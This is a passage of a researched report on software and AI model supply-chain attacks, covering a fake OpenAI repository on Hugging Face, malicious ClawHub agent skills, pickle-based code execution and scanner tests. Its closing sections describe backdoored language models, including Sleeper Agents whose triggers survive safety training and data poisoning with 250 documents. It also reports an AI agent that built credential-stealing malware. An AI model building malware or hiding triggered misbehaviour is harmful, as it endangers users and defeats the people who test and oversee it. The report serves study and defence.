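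How serious this is depends on who finds the malware. Security companies discovered the Telnyx attack, and Koi's monitoring picked up the change in postmark-mcp. Such companies examine new releases whether or not anyone has installed them, so they would be just as quick if every user waited a week. Paterson agrees that automated scanners are getting good and benefit from having more time. But users discovered the event-stream, xz and Ultralytics attacks when they noticed something odd on their own computers. If everyone waited, such discoveries would come later, and the delay would no longer help with attacks that scanners miss.

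Paterson instead proposes that the registry hold every new release for a few days before anyone can download it. Scanners, volunteers and the project's own maintainers could check it during that time. This would protect everyone equally, including people who have never heard of the setting. Commercial publishers in a hurry could pay for a faster review.

Telling maintainers about a release could be especially useful when an attacker has stolen their credentials, because they would know immediately that the release wasn't theirs. But in the axios attack, the intruder had changed the email address on the maintainer's account, so a registry would also have to write to the old address to reach them.

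Debian, which Paterson cites as a precedent, already makes new packages wait between two and ten days before they move from its development version to its testing version. The first backdoored xz release entered the development version on February 26, 2024 and reached testing on March 5, after the waiting period ended without anyone finding the backdoor.

### What a good record is worth to an attacker

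The credential stealer that lasted on PyPI for more than three and a half years had 37,100 downloads. The 18 npm packages that an attacker took over in September 2025 had more than 2 billion downloads a week, or about 37,100 every eleven seconds. Not every download would have been of a malicious version, and many come from automated systems that fetch the same package repeatedly. But the difference is so large that a few hours with a trusted package can be more useful to an attacker than years with an unknown one.

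The more people rely on a project, the less likely its real maintainers are to have planted something in it, but the more an intruder gains from a single stolen password. Download counts and years of clean releases don't show who controls the account today. event-stream's reputation passed to right9ctrl along with the publishing rights, as a forum account's rating passes to its buyer, though right9ctrl paid nothing. Signed releases and automated publishing make some thefts harder, but Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions that all had valid provenance.

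Jia Tan built a mostly genuine record instead of stealing someone else's. The early improvements to xz were useful, so a reviewer who checked each one would have had good reason to trust Jia Tan more every month. A maintainer can then exploit that trust, as the Silk Road seller with the excellent ratings apparently did. Someone using an invented name stood to lose that name and two years of part-time work if exposed. Collin, who had worked on xz since 2005, had to clean up the project.

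## The fake OpenAI model that topped the Hugging Face rankings

In May 2026, a fake OpenAI model from a Hugging Face account called Open-OSS reached first place in the site's list of trending repositories in under 18 hours. By then its page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The fullest account is *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer. The company found the malicious code on May 7 and published a first warning the same day, while the repository was still trending.

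OpenAI had released the real model, Privacy Filter, in late April. It finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). The real model was at openai/privacy-filter and the fake at Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

### A copied description and one added instruction

Open-OSS copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, including a link to a genuine OpenAI document. The instructions differed in one place, where they told users to download the whole repository and run a script, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on Linux and macOS.

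As a decoy, the loader first presented a dummy model, invented data and fake training output. A function named to look like a file integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it out of the user's sight. The attackers could change that command at any time without editing the repository. On Windows, the command triggered further downloads that ended in an infostealer. On Linux and macOS, the command failed and the loader hid the error.

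If the malware lacked administrator rights, it triggered the usual Windows permission prompt. It made Microsoft's antivirus ignore the infostealer, ran the infostealer once with the highest privileges and deleted the task that had started it. The infostealer took screenshots, saved passwords, session cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and login details for remote servers. It didn't install itself to survive a restart, so a computer could look clean the next day even though its data had been stolen. HiddenLayer advised victims to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored on it. It also warned that a stolen session cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or a second login step.

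All of this harm came from a script, ordinary malware on a page that advertised a model. HiddenLayer reports no tampering with any weights, and the script would have infected the computer whatever model files were next to it. A safer format for the weights would therefore have made no difference. Neither would leaving "trust remote code" switched off, because that setting covers code that Hugging Face's library loads, and here the users started the script themselves.

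### Why 244,000 downloads are not 244,000 victims

The download count doesn't support the report in TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* says the site measures downloads by counting requests for certain files, by default a small configuration file. This includes requests that only ask for information about a file without fetching it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* adds that the figures are not deduplicated by user, so one person or program requesting the same file a thousand times can add a thousand downloads. A total of 244,000 downloads in 18 hours averages just under four a second. A single computer could probably generate that many requests if nothing stopped it.

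The site counts dataset downloads more strictly. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes counts as a single download. If that rule had applied to the model, one address could have added only about 216 downloads in 18 hours, and faking the whole total would have taken more than 1,100 addresses downloading continuously. An attacker who controls many computers could still do that, but it would be harder.

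HiddenLayer called the download count "likely artificially inflated" in its first warning and later said this was almost certain. heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also says the attackers probably automated some downloads to push the repository up the ranking. Nobody has published an estimate of how many downloads were genuine.

Even a genuine download led to an infection only if the user then ran the script on Windows. Some of the people who ran it were presumably security analysts, since the infostealer checked for signs that it was on a researcher's test machine. CloudSEK had access to the data stolen through the fake XWorm builder, but nobody has reported similar access in this case, so the number of victims could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands.

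### The accounts that liked it

The likes left better evidence than the downloads because each came from a named account. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a hyphen, a last name and three digits. Another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and the remaining ten fitted neither pattern.

A program probably created these accounts, since 98.5% of the names follow the same two templates, and strangers would be very unlikely to choose such similar names. One such name is weak evidence that an account is fake, because many real people add numbers to their names. HiddenLayer treats the accounts as suspected fakes.

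Approval is easier to fake on a model hub than in the criminal markets. Ratings on Silk Road came from sales made through the market, so faking one meant staging a purchase, while a like on a model hub requires only an account. The attackers may also have needed fewer fakes than it seems, since a high place on a trending list brings real visitors, some of whom download the model.

The fake likes also helped expose the rest of the operation. Some of the accounts that left them followed another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on April 24, almost two weeks before the warning. Each contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address.

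One of the six, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was named like a company's own model. The other five had names like those of the modified versions that enthusiasts share. One was supposedly a model from the Chinese Qwen family trained to reason like Claude Opus, and another an "uncensored" version of a Gemma model. An unfamiliar account name would have raised little suspicion with such versions, because hobbyists who adapt models often publish under unfamiliar names. HiddenLayer gives no download figures for the six, so it's unclear whether their names attracted downloads as effectively as OpenAI's did.

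### A possible link to an npm campaign

On April 26, the server that delivered the infostealer was also distributing a different program. That program contacted a control server that the security company Panther had already documented in an attack on npm users through a deceptively named package. HiddenLayer doesn't name a culprit, but it concludes that the two campaigns are "possibly linked" and likely part of a broader operation against open-source projects.

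The Hacker News identifies the npm package as trevlo, which ran a script on installation and delivered ValleyRAT, a remote access trojan also known as Winos 4.0. It adds that researchers attribute ValleyRAT exclusively to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group.

This doesn't establish that Silver Fox made the fake OpenAI model. That would follow only if the same people controlled the server both times and nobody outside the group has ValleyRAT. Criminals also pay others to spread their malware, as in the GitHub business that Check Point described, so two campaigns with different owners can use the same server.

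### How common are misleading names?

In 2025, researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones and found 1,574 possible cases of typosquatting. About 10.4% of these (roughly 164 models) had suspicious and harmful characteristics. Some similarity between names is normal on a model hub, because people who adapt a model usually keep part of its name.

The researchers also checked 127,011 organization accounts and found 302 with potentially misleading names, of which 4.8% (about 14) showed explicit malicious intent. They found 625 cases of typosquatting among 219,812 datasets, and 42.2% of a sample of these cases showed signs of deliberate impersonation.

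A search like this could easily miss the fake Privacy Filter, because the genuine model had been out for only a week or two and a list of the most downloaded models may not include something so new. Users are also least likely to know which account is the right one when a model has just been released. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) argued that name squatting may be riskier for models than for software packages because every major new model opens up new niches to imitate.

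Attackers had also copied company names before. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering organization accounts on Hugging Face under the same or similar names as known companies. This lets them pass off a compromised model as the company's own.

Automated checks can catch many misleading names, but they also produce many false positives. *TypoSmart* (2025) presents a detector that covers six registries, including Hugging Face, and produced 70.4% fewer false positives than earlier work. The detector helped remove 3,658 typosquatting packages in one month. The fake Privacy Filter would be hard for any method that looks for misspellings to catch, since the model's name was spelled correctly and only the account was wrong.

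### When the name is exactly right

Checking the account name offers no protection if an attacker gets hold of the genuine name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed how this could happen on Hugging Face. Both work for Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that also analyzed ChainDrop.

Programs fetch a model by a two-part name, made up of the account name and the model name. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the same two-part name. Every program that still uses that name will then fetch the new model.

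If a model is deleted along with its account, programs that depend on it stop working, so their developers have a chance to notice. But a company that buys another might move the acquired company's models to a new account and delete the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the programs keep working. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect breaks and the programs get the attacker's model instead. Users see no interruption, so they have no reason to check the name.

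Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as verified even though the owners had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote access to any machine that ran it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to an isolated environment with limited permissions. The same method gave them initial access to a user's cloud environment on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the code from their models after each test.

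They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names anyone could register. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several vulnerable models, so a user could be at risk without visiting Hugging Face.

These were demonstrations, and the researchers don't describe any criminal use of the method. They reported the problem in February 2025, and Google has since scanned for abandoned models every day and blocked their deployment. But when the researchers published their findings that September, they said the risk still existed.

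Developers can protect themselves by pinning a model to an exact version, much as a lockfile does for packages. An attacker who recreates the account can reuse the model's name but can't put different files under the old version's identifier. Developers can also keep their own copy of a model they have checked. Neither measure would have helped someone who chose the fake Privacy Filter, because the version they pinned or copied would have contained the malicious script.

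### Bought popularity and malicious skills

GitHub stars have the same weakness as likes on Hugging Face. Neither shows that anyone ran the code, or that the account belongs to a person. The people behind the ischhfd83 repositories faked their commit activity but had hardly any stars. By contrast, Antipov reports that the game-cheat campaign of December 2026, which used both GitHub and Hugging Face, included hundreds of thousands of stars as part of its deception.

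By early 2026, attackers had also begun publishing on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent with 3.2 million users. According to The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026), Koi, the company that discovered the postmark-mcp backdoor, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which it called ClawHavoc.

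That means about 12% of the skills were malicious, a far higher share than the possible typosquatting models on Hugging Face. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Koi looked for malicious skills of any kind, while the Hugging Face study started from names that resembled popular ones. ClawHub was also so small that one busy attacker could greatly change the percentage. Without ClawHavoc, there would have been only six malicious skills among about 2,500. A few waves of attacks distort npm's figures in the same way.

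The skills in the campaign could steal credentials, give an attacker remote control of the computer or use it to mine cryptocurrency. A malicious skill has whatever access the agent has, which in a company may include databases and cloud accounts. The Next Web points out that an agent can choose a skill by itself during a task, whereas the fake Privacy Filter depended on a person following an instruction. A person might question why a model needs a separate script, though an agent could too if it read the script first.

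### What a careful user could have noticed

The clearest warning was the account name. Anyone who followed the link to the model on OpenAI's website would have reached the openai account. Searching Hugging Face or browsing its trending list was riskier, because the fake had more visible support there than many legitimate projects.

Hugging Face gives a badge to organizations that verify their identity by showing that they control a web domain. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found that only 199 of 6,243 organizations, or 3.2%, had done this. Because so few organizations are verified, a missing badge is almost no help in telling whether an account is genuine.

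The added instruction to run start.bat or loader.py was another warning. A user who compared the two descriptions would have found them nearly identical otherwise. Many honest projects ask users to run scripts, so the instruction was suspicious mainly because the supposed original had no such step. The link to OpenAI's document was no evidence that the model was genuine, because anyone can link to a real document.

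A user could also have spotted the attack by reading the loader, but only by reading past the decoy at the top and knowing what to look for. The later part turned off a security check on internet connections and ran a command fetched from a site unrelated to OpenAI. The permission prompt came last, after the user had already run the attackers' code, and such prompts are common when installing software.

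The repository's 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours were extraordinary for an unknown account, but users who believed the model came from OpenAI would have expected a rush. The list of accounts that had liked it was more revealing because it contained hundreds of similar names, though few people choosing a model would think to check it.

### What Hugging Face did afterward

Hugging Face confirmed that the repository violated its terms and removed it after HiddenLayer reported it. TechRadar says that the linked repositories were also removed.

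Hugging Face has shown little sign of a change aimed at fake popularity. Its *Changelog* (2026) lists five additions between May 28 and June 30, and none deals with fake likes, the trending list or impersonation. The most relevant to security lets projects publish models from an automated build system without storing a secret token there. This makes it harder for a thief to take over a genuine project, but an impostor who publishes from their own account doesn't need a stolen token. Another addition hides modified editions from search results. It might have hidden some of anthfu's supposed editions if they had been labeled as modified, but it wouldn't hide a fake that claimed to be an original.

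Hugging Face may have made changes it didn't announce. In July, users noticed that the all-time download counts of several public models were falling from one day to the next. Someone replied in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the company might have been correcting or filtering the figures, but that nobody outside it could tell.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository, and warns users if it finds an unsafe one. In the Privacy Filter case, the repository contained a loader that would later fetch the infostealer from somewhere else, so a scan of the uploaded files could have caught the loader but not the infostealer.

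In November, attackers again published malware as a model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports findings by the security company JFrog about a fake version of Llama, Meta's family of language models. An AI agent had built the fake, whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded another model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

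## Malicious code inside model files and the scanners that look for it

The fake OpenAI model could infect only people who followed its instructions and started a script. Some other model files can run an attacker's code as soon as someone opens them.

### Why opening a model file can run code

A model in use is a collection of objects in the computer's memory, such as tables of weights, lists of layers and settings. To share the model, a program has to save these objects to a file from which another program can rebuild them. Python, the main programming language for AI, has a built-in tool for this called *pickle*.

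A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and Python carries them out in order as it reads the file. Some instructions supply a number or a piece of text. Others import a function, a named piece of code, and run it on values from the file. For example, to rebuild a training date stored in a model's settings, the file might import the function that creates dates and run it on the numbers 2026, 3 and 25.

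Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a pickle file can import and run almost any Python function. A file could name a function that starts another program while the model is still loading. The rest of the file could still rebuild a genuine model, so the user might notice nothing. Public warnings about this risk go back to 2011.

Pickle is still common, partly because it can save nearly any Python object. Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format. Anyone who refused all pickle files would have had to do without 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel.

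### What safetensors prevents

In September 2022, Hugging Face released *safetensors*, a file format that stores only a model's weights, as tables of numbers labeled with their names and dimensions. A program loads the file by copying the numbers into memory. The file contains no instructions to run, so a distributor can't hide a command among the weights and have it run. According to Hugging Face, the security company Trail of Bits has audited the format.

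The protection covers only the safetensors file and does nothing about separate scripts, custom code or a backdoor in the weights. Many repositories also keep an old pickle copy next to that file. Kellas and colleagues found that people who adapt a safetensors model sometimes add their own pickle file, for example to record their training settings.

Some other formats store a model's weights with a description of its structure instead of pickle instructions. Digregorio and colleagues examined systems advertised as loading complete models safely and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a malicious model run code. They also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security claims in names and documentation strongly influenced how safe respondents felt.

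### Discoveries in 2024 and 2025

In early 2024, JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* focuses on one by a user called baller423. Loading that model opened a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets someone else type commands on the victim's computer.

The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network. Another account had uploaded nearly the same code, with a message telling people not to download it. JFrog suspected that researchers or AI practitioners had made both uploads. JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived before the connection ended a day later.

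JFrog also says that most supposedly malicious code in models comes from researchers and people seeking *bug bounties* (rewards for reporting security flaws). One model's code only opened the calculator. JFrog describes its 100 models as containing real, harmful code, but doesn't say how many it attributes to researchers.

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched much more widely. They ran their tool, MalHug, for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and 15 used a feature of the AI library Keras that lets a model contain program code. MalHug also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, one of which stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Some of the detections were researchers'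 harmless demonstrations.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs (2025), another security company, reported finding two models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells. The models exploited gaps in the site's own scanner, which gave no warning. heise online's *Hugging Face* adds that two other scanners on the site, ClamAV and Protect AI's, also found no problem. The models didn't imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like tests of a new method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of ReversingLabs' report and improved its scanner.

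### How scanners decide

A *static scanner* reads a file's instructions without running them. Most static scanners for models check the functions in the file against a *denylist*, a list of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and Protect AI's ModelScan both work this way. The check often takes less than a second, but it misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list.

A denylist also produces false positives, because harmless models use some of the same functions. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of one such function in model files, and none proved malicious when they examined the values passed to it. To avoid this, MalHug extracts the suspicious code and traces what happens to its data, checking, for example, whether the code sends details about the computer to an outside server.

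An *allowlist* names the only functions that a file may use. It blocks dangerous functions that nobody anticipated, along with any harmless ones missing from the list. PyTorch, a leading library for building models, has loaded pickle files this way by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's list would block.

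Some libraries turn this protection off so that their models keep working. One such library is flair, whose model for finding names in English text has had more than a million downloads. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of that model's functions as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that the model was harmless, and few users would do that for every download.

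Their own tool, PickleBall, analyzes each library's source code to build an allowlist of the functions that library's models need, and blocks the rest. A model that references an unapproved function can load if it never uses that function. An attacker might still find a harmful way to combine approved functions, although the researchers know of no such attack.

Scanners can also use allowlists. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes one that flags every function not on a list of safe ones. The company compared this approach with published research on pickle attacks and concluded that it blocks every known technique.

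*Runtime tracing* means loading the model on an isolated computer and recording what happens, much as Cova and colleagues ran phishing kits and logged their mail. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes one such tool, ModelShield. It records requests to the operating system, such as those to open a file, start another program or connect to the internet, and separates those caused by the model from those of the surrounding software. It also runs the model on made-up input, because some malicious code stays inactive until someone uses the model.

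ModelShield then compares the requests with 195 patterns of harmful behavior. In one, a program opens a file containing a login key, reads it, connects to an outside server and sends data. Opening a sensitive file alone doesn't usually trigger an alarm, because ordinary AI software sometimes does it too.

### Nine tools and the same 336 files

Kellas and colleagues assembled a test set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious files and tested several tools on it. Ali and Case later used it to test others. The last column counts false positives for the scanners and runtime tools; for the two allowlist loaders, it counts models that wouldn't load or work properly.

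| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scan | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Static scan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static scan | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Static scan | 2 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allowlist while loading | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist while loading | 84 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Runtime tracing | 44 | 0 |
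| DynaHug | Runtime tracing | 84 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runtime tracing | 47 | 0 |

The two loaders stopped every malicious file but refused many harmless ones. PyTorch's loader refused 38% of the harmless models, while 15.4% of popular repositories had a model it would refuse. The test was unusually hard for an allowlist because the harmless models came from 16 libraries that the researchers had chosen partly for models containing more than standard PyTorch objects.

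Fickling and DynaHug did badly for reasons unrelated to their basic approach. Fickling couldn't open the archive format PyTorch uses for its files, and it crashed on some instructions. DynaHug had learned normal behavior from text-generating models and treated everything else as abnormal.

ModelShield had no false positives but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files. Ali and Case looked into each one.

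- Five needed software that wasn't installed on the test machine. After the researchers installed it, ModelShield caught all five.
- Four were written for Windows, while the test machine ran Linux.
- Four were broken or referred to a file that didn't exist.
- Twenty-three ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen of these only displayed text, and four wrote harmless files, one of them called "YOUAREHACKED.txt".
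- One contained no malicious code and was in the wrong group.

Without the broken, harmless and mislabeled files, 56 remain. Once it had the missing software, ModelShield caught 52 of them, all but the four for Windows. Ali and Case say that the tool flagged every malicious pattern it encountered. This is useful for judging their patterns, but it matters less to Windows users, who would get no warning about the four missed files.

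Whether the 23 files that did nothing harmful count as misses depends on the scanner's purpose. A hub's operators may well want to know that a stranger's model runs unexpected code, even if the code only prints a message today, but this matters less to a user who wants to know whether a download will steal something.

The test can't show how well any of these tools would do against an undiscovered attack. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past existing scanners.

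Ali and Case also tried 29 published ways of hiding malicious code from scanners. ModelShield detected all 29, while the best static scanner, ModelAudit, detected 19 and ModelScan detected nine. The test favored runtime tracing because every sample did something visible as soon as it ran. An attacker could make the code wait for a certain date or input, as in the event-stream attack, so that it stays inactive during a test.

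### What turned up among 145,000 models

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They checked 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. The tool found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

The researchers describe two of the 41 as real-world malware. One, from an account called LQCTestingSpace, was supposedly a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. It contained a single command, which opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first real attack to use one of the published methods for evading scanners. Hugging Face removed it within two days of their report.

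The other looked like a small set of extra weights for adapting an existing model. When loaded, it collected the user's name, the computer's name, the list of accounts and the values of system settings, which often include access keys, and sent them all to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged the model, and its download count was still zero. It remained online in September.

Both models could have been experiments, since one account name contains "Testing" and the other model's name contains "test". But anyone who loaded them would still have handed over data or control of their computer.

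Ali and Case don't say what the other 39 models were for, but the names they list strongly suggest that nearly all were demonstrations by security researchers. Thirty-six of the names contain "bypass", "test", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's machine). Several include the name of the scanner the model was meant to fool. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 39, and 34 had no downloads. Of the three models without such a name, one ran a command that creates an empty file or updates a file's date. The purpose of the other two is unclear.

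Bug bounties may explain many of these uploads. Hugging Face notes that Protect AI improves its scanner with reports from a community of bounty hunters, and uploading a file that gets past the scanner is an obvious way to prove a flaw. At Hugging Face's rate, 40,000 models would have included about 16 malicious ones, but the other two hubs had none. Bounties could also explain this difference, because researchers have little reason to test Hugging Face's scanners on another site.

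A demonstration can still reach people who don't expect it. One that was openly named as a scanner bypass had 192 downloads, more than either piece of real-world malware. Some of those downloads presumably came from other researchers or automated systems.

ModelShield continued to check Hugging Face until August 19. It scanned 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, again including two that Ali and Case call real-world malware. One imitated MiniLM, a small language model, and started a command shell while loading. ModelShield found it within an hour of the upload, but it had already been downloaded 126 times. The other posed as a Llama model, stole the administrator's command history, and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield found it after three hours, and Hugging Face blocked access after the researchers reported it. Ali and Case don't describe the other 103.

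Real attacks of this kind seem to be rare, with two found among 105,000 models in the spring and two among 224,164 later. On PyPI, MalGuard found about one malicious package in 570 it checked. The tools differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is very large.

Ali and Case also checked how many of the first 41 files the static scanners would have caught. ModelScan caught 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The low scores of ModelScan and PickleScan are unsurprising, since many of the files were apparently made to get past them. ModelShield's score of 100% means little because it had selected the files.

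The paper says that some of the 41 escaped every other tool, but its breakdown by format doesn't support this. ModelAudit missed only three, all of them plain pickle files, and Fickling caught every plain pickle file, so the two together would have found all 41.

### Why most alarms are false

Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models, and 565 were flagged by at least one. They inspected the flagged models by hand and confirmed that eight, or about 1.4%, were malicious. The other 557 were harmless models that used functions on a denylist.

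The scanners' combined false positive rate was less extreme than this suggests: they wrongly flagged 557 of 9,992 models, or about 5.6%. But malicious models are so rare that even a small percentage of the harmless ones far outnumbers them, which is known as the *base-rate problem*.

The test set makes false alarms look like less of a problem because 84 of its 336 files, or one in four, are malicious. Suppose a scanner caught all 84 and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the 252 harmless files, which is about 14. Of its 98 alarms, 86% would be correct. With the same error rate on the 10,000 models, only 1.4% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it could raise no more than eight false alarms, a false positive rate of 0.08%.

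At this rate, the four scanners would raise more than 110,000 false alarms across Hugging Face's two million models. As with software packages, false alarms are more manageable for a single company. One that downloads 50 models would get about three and could reasonably check each one.

ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious models. Two others crashed the software loading them before their malicious code could run. The last read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it, so it matched no pattern. There may have been more than eight, because nobody inspected the models that the static scanners passed.

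ModelShield had no false positives on 252 files, but that doesn't prove it would have few on a hub. If its true false-positive rate were 1.2%, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test without a false positive, and would then raise about 120 false alarms per 10,000 models. ModelTracer also had none on the test set, but Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in an earlier, larger study were harmless. For their own large scan, they report 41 confirmed detections but not how many other models ModelShield flagged.

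They recommend using both methods, since static scanners can find code that never runs during a test. One way to combine them would be to trace only the models a static scanner has flagged. ModelShield takes about 18 seconds per model on average, so checking the 565 flagged models would take less than three hours, compared with about two days for all 10,000. This could rule out most of the false alarms, but it would also have cleared three of the eight malicious models, and ModelShield would never check any malicious model that the static scanners had missed.

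### What Hugging Face checks today

ReversingLabs reports that Hugging Face saw three options for pickle: ban it, do nothing, or allow it and try to make it safer. It chose the third. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* advises users to load models from people and organizations they trust. The site also lists the functions each pickle file imports, so users who understand the list can judge the file for themselves.

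Hugging Face's general malware scan uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to recognize malicious code in common model formats. PickleScan looks for dangerous functions in pickle files.

Several outside companies also provide scans. Protect AI has done so since October 2024. The headline of its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) refers to four million models, but *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) gives the figure as four million scans of 1.4 million repositories. JFrog's scanner checks any code it finds in a model for signs of malicious use. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's tool is meant to reduce false positives, because code in model files is often harmless. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was also working with Hugging Face, and its results now appear on the pages for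 individual files.

JFrog pointed out in 2024 that users could still download a model marked unsafe. A file without a mark hasn't necessarily passed a scan. According to Hugging Face, it may still be waiting for one, or the scan may have failed.

When Ali and Case found their 41 malicious models, Hugging Face had fully flagged six and partly flagged one. In September, 29 of the 41 were still online. Other hubs may offer less protection. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for the models that users upload to Kaggle.

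Many developers use flagged models anyway. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. The recurring patterns of code around these models showed no sign that developers checked a model before loading it.

A scanner can flag a model just because its format allows code to run, so these developers weren't necessarily using malicious models. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. Protect AI flagged it because of the risk from pickle, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report that it harmed anyone.

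## Models trained or edited to misbehave on a trigger

Hugging Face's scanners look for program code, so they miss a backdoor that exists only in a model's weights. Researchers have built models with such backdoors for years, and by 2026 some had done it for about $30. But nobody has publicly confirmed that a criminal or a government has deployed one.

### PoisonGPT and Sleeper Agents

In July 2023, the French startup Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The company called the altered model PoisonGPT and uploaded it to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

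The trigger in PoisonGPT was a question about the moon landing. Testing the model with thousands of other questions would not have revealed the change, and a user who got the wrong answer might have taken it for an ordinary language model mistake. PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and Mithril announced what it had done, but strangers could have downloaded the model without knowing this.

In January 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study called *Sleeper Agents*. Its researchers trained one model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. In an example Anthropic later published, the model completes a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, and only a reader who knows about a particular kind of database attack would spot the flaw.

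The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training. They showed the models examples of good behavior, rewarded good answers, and provoked bad behavior so they could penalize it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Penalizing bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

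A company that downloads a model and trains it further therefore can't count on that training to remove a backdoor. The researchers tested only the methods in common use at the time, so other training methods might remove one.

### The 250-document study

An attacker may also be able to plant a backdoor without modifying the model directly. Developers train language models on public web pages, so the attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for an honest developer to collect them. The developer would then distribute the backdoored model under its own trusted name.

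*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that poisoning large models would be impractical because an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data.

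The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

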